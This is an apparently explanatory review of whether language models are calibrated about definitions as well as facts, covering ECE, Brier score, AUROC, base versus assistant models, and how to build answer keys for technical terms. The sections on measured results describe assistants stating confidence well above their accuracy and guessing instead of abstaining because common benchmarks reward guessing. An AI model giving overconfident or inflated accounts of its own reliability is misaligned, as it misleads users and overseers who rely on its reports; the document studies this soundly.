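# Are language models calibrated about concepts and definitions as well as facts?

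## Calibration, facts and concepts

A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a computer program trained on large amounts of text that answers questions in ordinary prose. A model is calibrated when its confidence in its answers matches how often they are right. Researchers have measured calibration mostly on factual questions, such as birth years and capital cities. They have measured it much less on questions about what technical terms mean and how quantities are defined, where a mistake can ruin a result even if every number is correct.

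A model can get every count right and still give a wrong answer because it confuses two definitions, such as those of the false positive rate and the false discovery rate. Suppose a test screens 1,000 cases, of which 50 are real positives. It flags 100 cases, of which 40 are real positives and 60 are false positives. The false positive rate divides those 60 by the 950 real negatives, which gives 6.3%. The false discovery rate divides them by the 100 flagged cases, which gives 60%. *Evaluating the performance of drug-repurposing technologies*, a review of methods for finding new uses for old drugs, prints the formulas one after the other. The false positive rate is FP/(FP + TN) and the false discovery rate is FP/(FP + TP), where FP, TN and TP count false positives, true negatives and true positives. The formulas differ by one letter, but a model that swaps them here gives an answer that is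 off by almost a factor of ten, and checking its counts and arithmetic would not reveal the mistake.

People make similar mistakes. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* (2026) opens with the error of concluding that a positive result on the usual blood test for prostate cancer almost certainly means cancer, because about 86% of patients with the disease test positive. People also use the terms inconsistently. *The N-Pact Factor* (2014), a study of psychology journals, defines the false positive rate of a literature as false positives divided by all significant results, rather than by all tests where there is no real effect. The pharmacologist David Colquhoun has used several names for one quantity. In *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values*, Colquhoun (2014) imagined 1,000 drug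 trials in which 900 drugs do nothing. At the usual threshold, 45 of the 900 (5%) come out positive by chance, alongside 80 real successes, so 45 of the 125 positive results (36%) are false. He called the 36% the false discovery rate. In *Response to comment by Loiselle & Ramchandra (2015)*, Colquhoun (2015) wrote that "false-positive rate" might have been the better term, and in *The reproducibility of research and the misinterpretation of p-values*, Colquhoun (2017) settled on "false positive risk", abbreviated FPR. The published text that language models learn from therefore uses "FPR" for fractions with either denominator.

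### What calibration measures

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, state the condition for perfect calibration: for every confidence p between 0 and 1,

P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p

If a model is calibrated, about 80 of every 100 answers it gives with a confidence of 0.8 should be right. Calibration applies to groups of answers, since a single answer is either right or wrong.

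If a model gives ten answers at 90% confidence and six are right, its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 30 percentage points. The model is overconfident on these answers, meaning that its average confidence is higher than its accuracy. Ten answers is a small sample, but a perfectly calibrated model would get six or fewer right only about 1.3% of the time, assuming its errors are independent.

Real data sets contain answers at many levels of confidence, and the most common summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The analyst sorts N answers into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers nₖ in it:

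ECE = Σₖ (nₖ/N) · |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

The ten answers above fall into one bin, so their ECE is |0.6 − 0.9| = 0.3. The formula takes absolute values, so underconfidence could equally produce an ECE of 0.3, and a claim of overconfidence also needs the signed difference. ECE also depends on how the bins are chosen. Guo and colleagues use bins of equal width. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), an early study from the AI company Anthropic, uses ten bins with an equal number of predictions in each.

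The Brier score does without bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence pᵢ and the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/N) · Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better, and a model that puts 50% on everything scores 0.25. In the example, each right answer contributes (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each wrong one contributes (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, for an average of 0.33, which is worse than that baseline. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster gets the best expected score only by giving the true probability.

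Neither measure is the same as accuracy, and ECE is a poor guide to whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. This separation is called discrimination, and the usual measure of it is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Ties count as half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The four imaginary models below each get six out of ten answers right, and the ECE uses ten bins of equal width.

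| Confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on every answer | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 on every answer | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 0.95 on right answers, 0.85 on wrong ones | 0.37 | 0.29 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 on right answers, 0.1 on wrong ones | 0.10 | 0.01 | 1.0 |

All four have an accuracy of 60%. The model with a flat 0.6 has a perfect ECE and gives a user no help in deciding which answers to check; Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, use the same case to separate calibration from discrimination. The model with 0.95 and 0.85 is badly overconfident, yet a user who set the threshold at 0.9 would catch every error. (With five bins instead of ten, its ECE falls to 0.31, though not one answer has changed.)

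The difference matters in practice. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71, near the low end of the 0.70 to 0.85 range they found in the literature on factual questions. To cut the error rate to 5% by withholding low-confidence answers, the model had to withhold 52% of its right answers.

ECE can also favor the less useful of two signals in real data. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared the confidence that small Qwen2.5 models stated with the agreement among their repeated answers, on 842 questions of factual recall and mathematics. They split the Brier score into three parts:

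Brier score ≈ reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the squared calibration gap, so lower is better. Resolution is how much accuracy varies between groups of answers with different confidence. Uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy, so it is the same for both signals. Stated confidence had about half the ECE (0.033 against 0.068), but it also had half the resolution (0.032 against 0.064) and a worse Brier score (0.171 against 0.147). The models were right on only 28% of these questions, and their stated confidence, after rescaling, mostly stayed close to that average. Reports that a model is calibrated about definitions should include a Brier score or an AUROC with the ECE, since a low ECE may come from confidence that stays near the average accuracy.

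Developers publish little about their models' calibration. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed the technical reports for nine model families, including those for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. They describe the review as illustrative and say they may have missed some results.

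### Where a confidence comes from

All these measures need a number for each answer, and there are three common ways to get one.

A language model writes text in tokens, which are roughly words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. This works well as a measure of confidence when the answer is a single token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option. It works poorly for free text because the same answer can be worded in many ways. As Kadavath and colleagues point out, the probability is split between "Washington" and longer ways of naming the same man. The problem is worse for definitions than for names. If a definition has 30 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, the product is about 4%. The geometric mean, which corrects for length, is 90%, but neither figure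 is the probability that the definition is right.

An answer's token probability also depends on the text before it. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held each answer fixed and changed only the prompt. Across five open models and four sets of questions, the average length-corrected probability was 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had produced the answer. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, changing the prompt reversed whether the token probability or the model's stated confidence was better calibrated.

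Verbalized confidence is a probability or rating that the model gives in words or numbers, such as "I am 80% sure". Researchers can ask for it on any task and from any model, even one that does not expose token probabilities, and it is the form of confidence that users see. But it varies with the format and language of the question. Ghosh and colleagues asked for it as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and as a choice between answering and passing in a game where wrong answers lost points. The three measures barely correlated, with coefficients from −0.07 to 0.25. About 87% of the numerical ratings were 90 or higher, yet in more than a quarter of those cases the same model chose to pass in the game. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) found that on multiple-choice questions, verbalized confidence was about as well calibrated as token probabilities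 in English but clearly worse in African languages, where its ECE was 0.56, against 0.43 for token probabilities.

Researchers measure sampled confidence by asking a model the same question many times, with some randomness in its output, and checking how often the answers agree. The standard method, described by Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, is to group the answers by meaning and take the share of the largest group. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" count as one answer, so if eight of ten replies are in that group, the sampled confidence is 80%. Nakkiran and colleagues use a second language model to reduce each reply to a short form before grouping. This is easy for city names, but two definitions of the false discovery rate may differ only in the denominator, and careless grouping would merge them.

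Agreement among a model's samples is not enough to show that a definition is right, because a model can be consistently wrong. For *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, Wu and Xiao (2026) wrote 761 multiple-choice questions about the in-house vocabulary of an invented trading desk and an invented restaurant group, and gave them to DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese open-weight model, without the definitions. It got 229 wrong. On 93 of those, ten further samples all repeated the same wrong option, for a sampled confidence of 100%. The worst cases were familiar words with a new local meaning. On these, disagreement between samples detected errors with an AUROC of only 0.56, and low verbalized confidence did so with an AUROC of 0.46, slightly worse than chance. The test was hard because the model had no way to look up the meanings, and it does not show that models are as bad at detecting their errors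 about standard terms.

Hedging and refusals also indicate confidence, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense list them instead of sampling. They are closer to what a user reads in an ordinary conversation, but someone has to interpret them to get a number.

### Facts and concepts

A factual question is about a particular thing or event, while a conceptual question is about what a term means, what falls under it, or how a quantity is defined. This distinction follows *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025), which contrasts the haiku with Abraham Lincoln's year of birth. A haiku is a concept because it consists of rules that determine whether any given poem is a haiku. Lincoln's birth in 1809 is a fact because it comes with no general rule for classifying other things.

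Mancoridis and colleagues treat an interpretation of a concept as a function f that assigns 1 or 0 to every relevant piece of text, according to whether it counts as a valid use of the concept. One function, f*, is correct. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables holds a different function, and every haiku that person writes will be wrong in the same way. A wrong concept produces errors wherever someone applies it, as the swapped denominator would in every table of test results, whereas a wrong birth year affects only the claims that depend on that date. When a person defines a concept correctly, that is good evidence that they hold the right function, but language models often define a concept correctly and then misapply it. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding. The distinction between facts and concepts is less sharp than the example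 suggests, since what a word means is also a fact about how people use it.

"Confidence about a concept" can refer to at least four things, and the false discovery rate serves to tell them apart.

- **That the term exists.** Statisticians do use the phrase "false discovery rate". They do not use "false recovery quotient", and a model that meets the phrase should abstain, that is, say that it does not know the term or that the term does not seem to exist.
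- **What the term means.** The false discovery rate is the share of flagged cases that are not real. Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, tested knowledge of this kind with 4,618 definitions from an international standard and a falsified version of each. In one, they cut the words "of a neural network" from the definition of a hyperparameter. Most of the five models, among them GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, caught the falsified versions but also rejected many of the correct ones. The study measured accuracy and recorded no confidence, so it leaves open whether the models were calibrated.
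- **Whether a case falls under it.** Is a healthy patient whom the test flags a false positive? Such questions can be harder than they look. Wu and Xiao describe a distribution contract that limits "Trademarks" to the names in an appendix and obliges the distributor to report misuse of the Trademarks. Whether the distributor must report a confusingly similar name that is not on the list depends entirely on that definition.
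- **How a quantity is computed.** This covers which counts go above and below the line, in what units, and what happens in awkward cases, such as a test that flags nobody and leaves 0/0.

A model can be right about one of these and wrong about another, so no single number can express how sure it is about the false discovery rate. The model that swaps the two rates may be correctly certain that both terms exist and may label all 60 false positives correctly, but still give the wrong formula with 95% confidence.

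Pooling the four kinds of question can hide miscalibration. Suppose a model answers 100 questions of each kind, always at 90% confidence, and gets 100 right on existence, 95 on meaning, 90 on cases and 75 on computation. Its accuracy over all 400 questions is 90% and its ECE is zero, but it is overconfident by 15 points on computation.

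## How well calibrated models are on factual questions

AI assistants are usually more confident in their right answers to factual questions than in their wrong ones. They are still overconfident on average, most of all on hard questions. Base models, which have been trained only to predict text, are often better calibrated. A theory from 2025 explains why, and it has implications for definitions.

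### What the measurements found

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues gave base models multiple-choice questions with lettered options and used the probability the model assigned to each letter as its confidence. The largest models, with up to 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), were well calibrated across a wide range of subjects. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included a few solved examples. But it also depended on the question format. When the researchers replaced one option with "none of the above", both accuracy and calibration fell.

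They also trained models to estimate, before answering, the probability that they would get a question right. Models trained only on trivia gave estimates that still helped to separate the arithmetic and programming questions they could answer from those they could not, but the estimates were poorly calibrated on these new subjects. Good calibration on trivia is therefore weak evidence of good calibration on definitions.

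The broadest recent test of assistants' stated confidence is *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study. It tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, on six sets of questions. The models stated an average confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time.

That nine-point gap is an average over very different tasks. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test, where they got 59% right, and when they judged supplied answers, about half of which were false. On multiple-choice science questions, which were easy for them, 10 of the 11 models were underconfident.

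Michael and colleagues varied the difficulty of a question while keeping the task the same. They told each model a person's sex and an age the person had reached, then asked it to guess the age at death and give the probability that its guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Actuarial tables supplied the real probability. The models stated 34% for the one-year margin, where the real figure was 10%, and 81% for the 20-year margin, where it was 92%. Between the hardest and easiest versions, accuracy rose by 82 points but stated confidence rose by only 46, so the models were overconfident on the hardest version and underconfident on the easiest. Psychologists have long known this pattern in people as the hard-easy effect, and it complicates any comparison between factual and conceptual questions that differ in difficulty.

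The most accurate model is not necessarily the best calibrated. For *Confidence Bench* (July 2026), ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues wrote 200 multiple-choice questions, kept them private, and scored 15 models by the Brier score of their stated confidence. Lower scores are better, and someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% scores 0.1875. Five models did worse than that, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate, at 82.7%, while *Confidence Bench* names Claude Opus 4.6 as the best calibrated. This is weak evidence of a difference, because both models have a reported score of 0.103. A clearer example is a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question, who had a Brier score of 0.105 despite an accuracy of only 70.5%.

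The Brier score also rewards discrimination, so the model with the best score may not have the smallest gap between confidence and accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four question categories. Two of them, mathematics and spatial reasoning, are not factual in the sense used here. The other two are extreme cases. One asks for particular words in well-known books, and the other asks for things a model could hardly know, such as the color of a kiosk in Madrid on a given day.

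It is less clear whether reasoning before answering helps. On the lifespan questions in the study by Michael and colleagues, stated confidence correlated with the real probability at an average of 0.94 for the five models marketed as reasoning models and 0.48 for the other six. Those six included older and much smaller models, so reasoning may not be the whole cause. When ffrench-Constant and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of a single model, GPT-5, its Brier score improved from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, with no further gain at high effort (0.121). *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compares confidence before and after a model works on a question. Working on the question brought almost no improvement on trivia and made Claude Sonnet 4.6 considerably worse calibrated on logic problems.

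Results for models from the second half of 2026 differ widely. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash 100 trivia questions and kept 99. Sonnet got 92% right, and its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.05 and an AUROC of about 0.94. DeepSeek got 91% right, with an ECE of 0.03 and an AUROC of about 0.96. Agreement with three further samples predicted correctness less well, with an AUROC below 0.8 for both models, because they often repeated their mistakes. All three extra samples gave the same wrong answer on four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight.

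These good figures depend partly on corrections to the answer key. For example, the original key listed ten Grand Slam titles for the tennis player Jimmy Connors, so the right answer, eight, counted as a confident error. Before the corrections, the two models' accuracy was 88% and 86%. Meyer and colleagues rechecked only the answers that the key had marked wrong, so their corrections could only raise accuracy. The results are also imprecise because each model made only eight or nine errors.

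Other tests from the same months found large gaps between confidence and accuracy. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question answering by AI agents, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the plain questions and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

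The largest gap comes from a much harder task. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving. They excluded 13, mostly because the problems had already been solved or were defectively stated. On the remaining 87, the model gave itself an average 62% chance of success but resolved only nine (10%). Its forecasts still helped distinguish the problems it resolved from those it didn't, with an AUROC of 0.71. Forecasting success on future work differs from expressing confidence in an answer already given. The model also chose the problems itself, so the list favors those whose difficulty it had underestimated, and the gap would probably be smaller on problems that someone else had picked.

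The most recent figures, from December 2026, measure abstention rather than stated confidence. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall, Claude Fable 5.2 had both the highest accuracy (79%) and the highest net score (67). The net score rewards right answers, penalizes wrong ones and ignores refusals. If it is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, the model answered about 12% of the questions wrongly and abstained or answered only in part on the other 9%. It was therefore more likely to give a wrong answer than to abstain when it didn't have the right one. When Gemini 4 failed to give the right answer, it gave a wrong one only 4% of the time. The next lowest rate was 8%, from the tiny model LFM3-1.7B, so a model can have a low rate while knowing very little.

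### Why base models should be calibrated

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran and colleagues offer an explanation of why calibration appears in base models even though nobody trains for it. They use "concepts" to mean groups of answers with the same meaning, and they do not test whether models are calibrated about definitions.

The researchers measured sampled confidence, the share of a model's replies that give the same answer, using 50 replies to each question. If 35 of the 50 give Paris, the model's confidence in that answer is 70%.

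Next comes the training loss, the quantity that training reduces. For a base model, the loss on a piece of text is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that text. Suppose that on a certain set of questions the model puts 70% on its favorite group of answers, but that group is right only 60% of the time. The model could then do better by moving some probability from its favorite group to the others. The part of the average loss that depends on the choice of group would fall:

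at 70%: −0.6 · ln 0.7 − 0.4 · ln 0.3 ≈ 0.696

at 60%: −0.6 · ln 0.6 − 0.4 · ln 0.4 ≈ 0.673

The loss is lowest at 60%, the true share. Nakkiran and colleagues prove more generally that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this type, based only on the model's confidence in its most probable group, would reduce its loss.

To conclude that training finds such reductions, the researchers assume that it finds every improvement the model could easily learn. They consider this assumption plausible and cite partial theoretical support, but the proof does not establish it.

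A model writes one token at a time, and the first token already affects which answer it reaches. To make Paris answers less common overall, the model has to change its probabilities from the first token on, which requires an estimate of how likely it is to end up answering Paris. The adjustment is easy to learn if the model has such estimates throughout the answer, because the paper also proves that it then takes only a small extra computation. The main prediction is therefore that a base model should be calibrated when it can predict, from the question alone, how its answers will divide among the groups, even if it can't identify the right group.

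The researchers tested this in more than 650 experiments on Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters. They used four sets of questions: TriviaQA (trivia), SimpleQA (short factual questions chosen to be hard), GSM8K (school mathematics) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition mathematics). The models answered in a word or phrase, or in a full sentence. For the mathematics questions only, they also answered after chain-of-thought reasoning, in which they write out intermediate steps.

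| Model | Form of answer | What the theory predicts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Word or sentence | Calibrated | Nearly always well calibrated |
| Base | After reasoning (mathematics) | No guarantee | Underconfident |
| Assistant | Word or sentence | No guarantee | Often miscalibrated, usually overconfident |
| Assistant | After reasoning (mathematics) | No guarantee | Underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2 |

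Even base models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated when they answered directly, and more accurate base models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. Kadavath and colleagues did find that calibration improved with size, but they measured the probabilities of lettered options.

Nakkiran and colleagues explain that reasoning breaks the mechanism because a model cannot predict its final answer before it has done the work. Base models that reasoned were underconfident because many of their 50 attempts at a school mathematics problem went wrong along the way. Their most common answer was almost always right, but the share of attempts that agreed with it was well below 100%. This does not contradict the better results for reasoning models in the study by Michael and colleagues, because that study measured stated confidence. Nakkiran and colleagues tested reasoning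 only on mathematics, so their experiments do not show how it affects sampled confidence about facts.

The researchers also tested the proposed cause directly. For each of five Qwen base models, they trained a small add-on to predict which answers the model would give from the GSM8K question alone. Where the add-on predicted well, the model was also well calibrated. The large calibration errors occurred mostly where the model reasoned first and the add-on predicted poorly. This is good evidence for the role of foresight, but it comes from one model family and one set of questions.

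### Why training as an assistant changes this

The theory covers only training that minimizes the loss described above. Developers usually start turning a base model into an assistant by training it to imitate example conversations, which uses the same kind of loss. They then often train it to produce answers that people prefer or that a grader marks as correct, and the theory does not predict calibration after that. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one Mistral model and found that the version with further training on preferences was significantly miscalibrated, while the base version and the version trained only on example conversations were better calibrated.

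Rewarding right answers can make a model overconfident. Suppose the evidence available to a model supports one answer with a probability of 60% and another with 40%. The model minimizes its training loss by giving the two answers in those proportions, so its sampled confidence in the first answer is 60%, which matches the probability that the answer is right. If a right answer scores one point and a wrong one scores zero, answering in those proportions scores an average of 0.6 · 0.6 + 0.4 · 0.4 = 0.52 points, while always giving the first answer scores 0.60. Training for points therefore pushes the model toward always giving the first answer, which raises its sampled confidence to 100% even though that answer is still right only 60% of the time.

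*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared the base and assistant versions of six open models on multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. Confidence was measured as the probability the model assigned to the answer letter. In their usual chat format, the assistant versions were about five points more accurate on average, but their expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.22, compared with 0.06 for the base versions. The chat format accounted for only about 0.03 of that increase.

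The same researchers found that assistants are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own. They showed each model a question with a proposed answer, either as something the assistant had already said or as part of the user's message, and asked how likely it was to be right. Average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher for the assistant's version, depending on how they asked. They used each of the four options as the proposed answer, so the models were often rating answers they would not have chosen. The answers were the same in both versions, so the difference must come largely from who appeared to give them. An easy remedy is to present the model's answer as the user's when asking for its confidence, which reduced the calibration error but did not remove it.

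The damage to token probabilities may be partly reversible. Kadavath and colleagues found that assistants trained with human feedback looked miscalibrated at first, but a single adjustment of the temperature, a setting that spreads out or sharpens all the probabilities together, made them fairly well calibrated on several tests. This would be expected if training had exaggerated the differences between the answers' probabilities without changing their order.

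The way developers score their models may add to the problem. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore scores higher on average than abstaining. Of ten widely used tests they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit. Developers who choose models by such scores will favor models that guess.

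Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the instructions and to subtract t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. Answering then pays only if

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) > 0, which holds exactly when p > t.

With a threshold of 90%, the penalty for a mistake is nine points. A model that is 80% sure would lose a point on average by answering, so it should abstain.

This argument better explains why models answer when they should abstain than why the percentages they state are too high. A model could guess on every question and still say it was only 30% sure without lowering its score. The usual tests don't score stated confidence, so they do nothing to correct it when it is too high. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, claim more directly that reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards degrades calibration.

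A calibrated model can still make errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthday questions wrong, because no pattern connects people to their birthdays. The model can still be calibrated if its confidence on those questions is low.

### What the theory predicts for definitions

The predictions below are inferences from this work, which tested trivia and mathematics.

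A base model that answers directly should be fairly well calibrated about what common terms mean. For example, a question about what the false discovery rate is has a few likely answers, which differ mainly in the denominator, and a model could plausibly predict how often it would give each one. The case for calibration is weaker for long definitions. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026), which addresses longer scientific answers, notes that the original experiments used only short ones. Calibration also depends on grouping rules that put different definitions in separate groups. The theory doesn't guarantee calibration if the model has to reason before answering, as it might when computing a rate from a table of counts.

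Even where the mechanism works, it calibrates a model to the way people use a term, which may differ from the definition in the answer key. Suppose 70% of the relevant text defines the false positive rate as false positives divided by all real negatives, and 30% defines it as false positives divided by all positive results. A base model that matches its training text would give the first definition about 70% of the time. If the key always follows majority usage, the model's most likely answer will be right for every term with this split, so 70% confidence is too low. If the key instead follows a standard that most writers ignore, that answer will be wrong every time, and 70% is too high.

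Nakkiran and colleagues expect a similar failure on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, because it does not resemble the training text in the way their theory requires. The format may also matter, since Kadavath and colleagues found their largest models well calibrated on the same questions when the models chose among lettered options. Another difficulty is that a term can have different correct definitions in different fields. Kalai and colleagues exclude such cases from their theory, giving the example of a question about phones that turns out to mean landlines.

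Error rates on rare terms should depend on how much the terms' names reveal. The minimum error rate for birthdays applies to facts without any pattern, and a single company's in-house vocabulary has almost none. A term like "false discovery rate" is easier because its words hint at what to count. When a term's name reveals little, a calibrated base model should show low confidence by spreading its answers over several definitions. An assistant that has learned to maximize the number of right answers has a reason to give the most likely definition every time, and its samples would then mostly agree whether or not that definition is correct.

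## Choosing terms and deciding which definitions are right

Before scoring a model's confidence in a definition, a tester needs an answer key of definitions or classifications that count as right. An answer key for capital cities seldom causes trouble, but for terms the tester has to choose whose use of a word counts. The same confident answer can be marked right under one choice and wrong under another.

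Some terms get their meaning from a standard or a mathematical definition, and others from how experts use them. Some have several accepted senses, and some are in dispute, so even a model that knew everything about a term should not always be 100% confident in one definition.

### Terms with one right definition

When a standard defines a term, an answer is right if it means the same as the standard's definition. A model that has learned the definition well should be close to 100% confident in its answer. A model that has learned it only partly should be less confident, but only because of that gap, since the standard fixes what the term means.

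For mathematical terms, the answer key must also include equivalent definitions. For example, AUROC can be defined as the area under a curve or as the probability of ranking a right answer above a wrong one. A grader whose key listed only the area would mark the second definition wrong, even though the two are provably equal.

Most technical terms have no official definition, and people who use them often cannot say exactly what they cover. Hilary Putnam's *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975) explains how such words can still have a definite meaning. Putnam, a philosopher, could not tell an elm from a beech, and he had the same concept of both, that of a common deciduous tree. Yet when he said "elm" he was talking about elms, and he would have been wrong to apply the word to a beech. Nothing in his own mind distinguished the two, so he relied on other people who could tell the trees apart. In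 the same way, someone can buy a gold ring and talk about gold without knowing any test for it, as long as somebody else knows one. Putnam called this reliance on others the division of linguistic labor.

He thought that "chair" involves no such division, so ordinary usage can serve as the answer key for that word. For "gold" or "false discovery rate", the key should record what the relevant experts accept, even if most writers use the term differently. This matters for language models because experts write only part of the text that models are trained on, and a base model's confidence may follow common usage instead.

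Putnam's elm and beech example also shows that confidence can properly differ between questions about the same term. He could be almost certain that an elm is a deciduous tree, yet give only a 50% chance that the tree in front of him was an elm rather than a beech. Experts can also be wrong about what falls under their own terms. Putnam held that "water" referred to the same liquid in 1750 as in 1950, although nobody in 1750 knew its chemical composition. An answer key built from experts' judgments therefore needs to record when they were made.

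Some philosophers deny that experts determine what an ordinary speaker means by a word. A tester can avoid that argument by asking how people in a particular field use the term. *Concept definition review* (Molenaar, van den Berg and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for studying terminology in one such field, software engineering.

*Express Your Doubts* (2025) argues that the share of people who give an answer is not the probability that the answer is right. Suppose a tester polls 21 experts on whether a definition is right, and about 70% say yes. A calibrated model need not be 70% confident that the definition is right. If each expert has a 70% chance of being right and they err independently, the majority of 21 is right about 97% of the time, so a model given the vote should be about 97% confident in the majority's answer. That figure would be lower if the experts had learned from the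 same textbook, because their errors would not be independent.

### Several senses, or none agreed

The vocabulary standard *Systems and software engineering* (ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, 2017) gives three definitions of "error": a human action that produces an incorrect result, the difference between a measured value and the true one, and an erroneous state of a system. It gives five definitions of "event" and nine of "implementation", one of which is just "construction". If a question gives no context, any of a term's definitions is right, so a model that knows one of them should be nearly certain of its answer, though much less certain which sense a particular author had in mind.

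Sampled confidence is misleading for such terms, because a model's answers can differ without being wrong. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with headache drugs. Suppose a model is asked 20 times for an over-the-counter headache drug, and answers ibuprofen 12 times, acetaminophen 6 times and something wrong twice. Eighteen of the 20 answers are right, but measuring confidence by agreement gives ibuprofen only 60% and acetaminophen only 30%.

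Wang and colleagues then wrote 12,000 factual questions, each with one, two, four or six right answers. As the number of right answers increased from one to six, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from 2024, rose from 48% to 62%, but its confidence as measured by agreement fell from 51% to 36%. Its verbalized confidence fell only from 95% to 92% and was far too high throughout.

A question usually works better if it gives enough context that only one sense fits. Another remedy is to list every accepted sense in the answer key and add up the model's confidence across them, but a long list makes the test easy, since a vague answer about "implementation" has a good chance of fitting one of nine definitions.

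Terms are harder when experts dispute their definitions, as biologists do with "species" and AI safety researchers do with terms such as "deception". These experts already know the rival definitions, so polling more of them would not uncover a right answer that some had missed. The best way to answer an open question is to describe the dispute, and a model can be highly confident in that description.

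If the test forces a choice, the confidence should match the division of opinion. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, state the condition as

P(a randomly chosen expert agrees with the answer | confidence = p) = p

If 70% of experts would choose one definition of a species, a calibrated model that gives this definition should be 70% confident. Testers more often count the majority's answer as the only right one, which rewards overconfidence. Tao and colleagues showed this with artificial data that included a group of cases on which opinion split 70 to 30. When they adjusted a small model's confidence to fit the majority's answers, its calibration error fell from 3.3% to 1.1% measured against the majority, but rose from 6.3% to 9.6% measured against the actual division of opinion.

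A 70% vote can therefore justify about 97% confidence if the minority is mistaken, or 70% if the term is really in dispute. The votes alone do not show which is the case, so the tester has to decide before scoring. For a disputed term, the tester also has to specify which experts count, because another group might split differently.

### A standard's definition and a term's usual meaning

A term can have an official definition that few people would recognize. Most readers take "errata" to mean a list of corrections to a published text, but ISO/IEC/IEEE define errata as "severe service-disrupting bugs for which there is no known workaround". They also define an epoch as a period during which an object displays a particular behavior, whereas in machine learning it is one pass through the training data.

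The questions "What does 'errata' mean?" and "How does ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765 define 'errata'?" therefore have different right answers. A well-calibrated model might be 95% confident that it knows the usual meaning and 20% confident that it knows the standard's wording. If a tester asks for the meaning but scores the answer against the standard, the model will look badly overconfident on such terms even though it answered the question correctly.

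Official keys also contain mistakes and change over time. In the 2017 edition, the definition of "event sequence analysis" breaks off after the word "per". The printed standard is a snapshot of an online database that its editors keep updating, so a tester should record the edition or the download date.

### The test of software engineering terms

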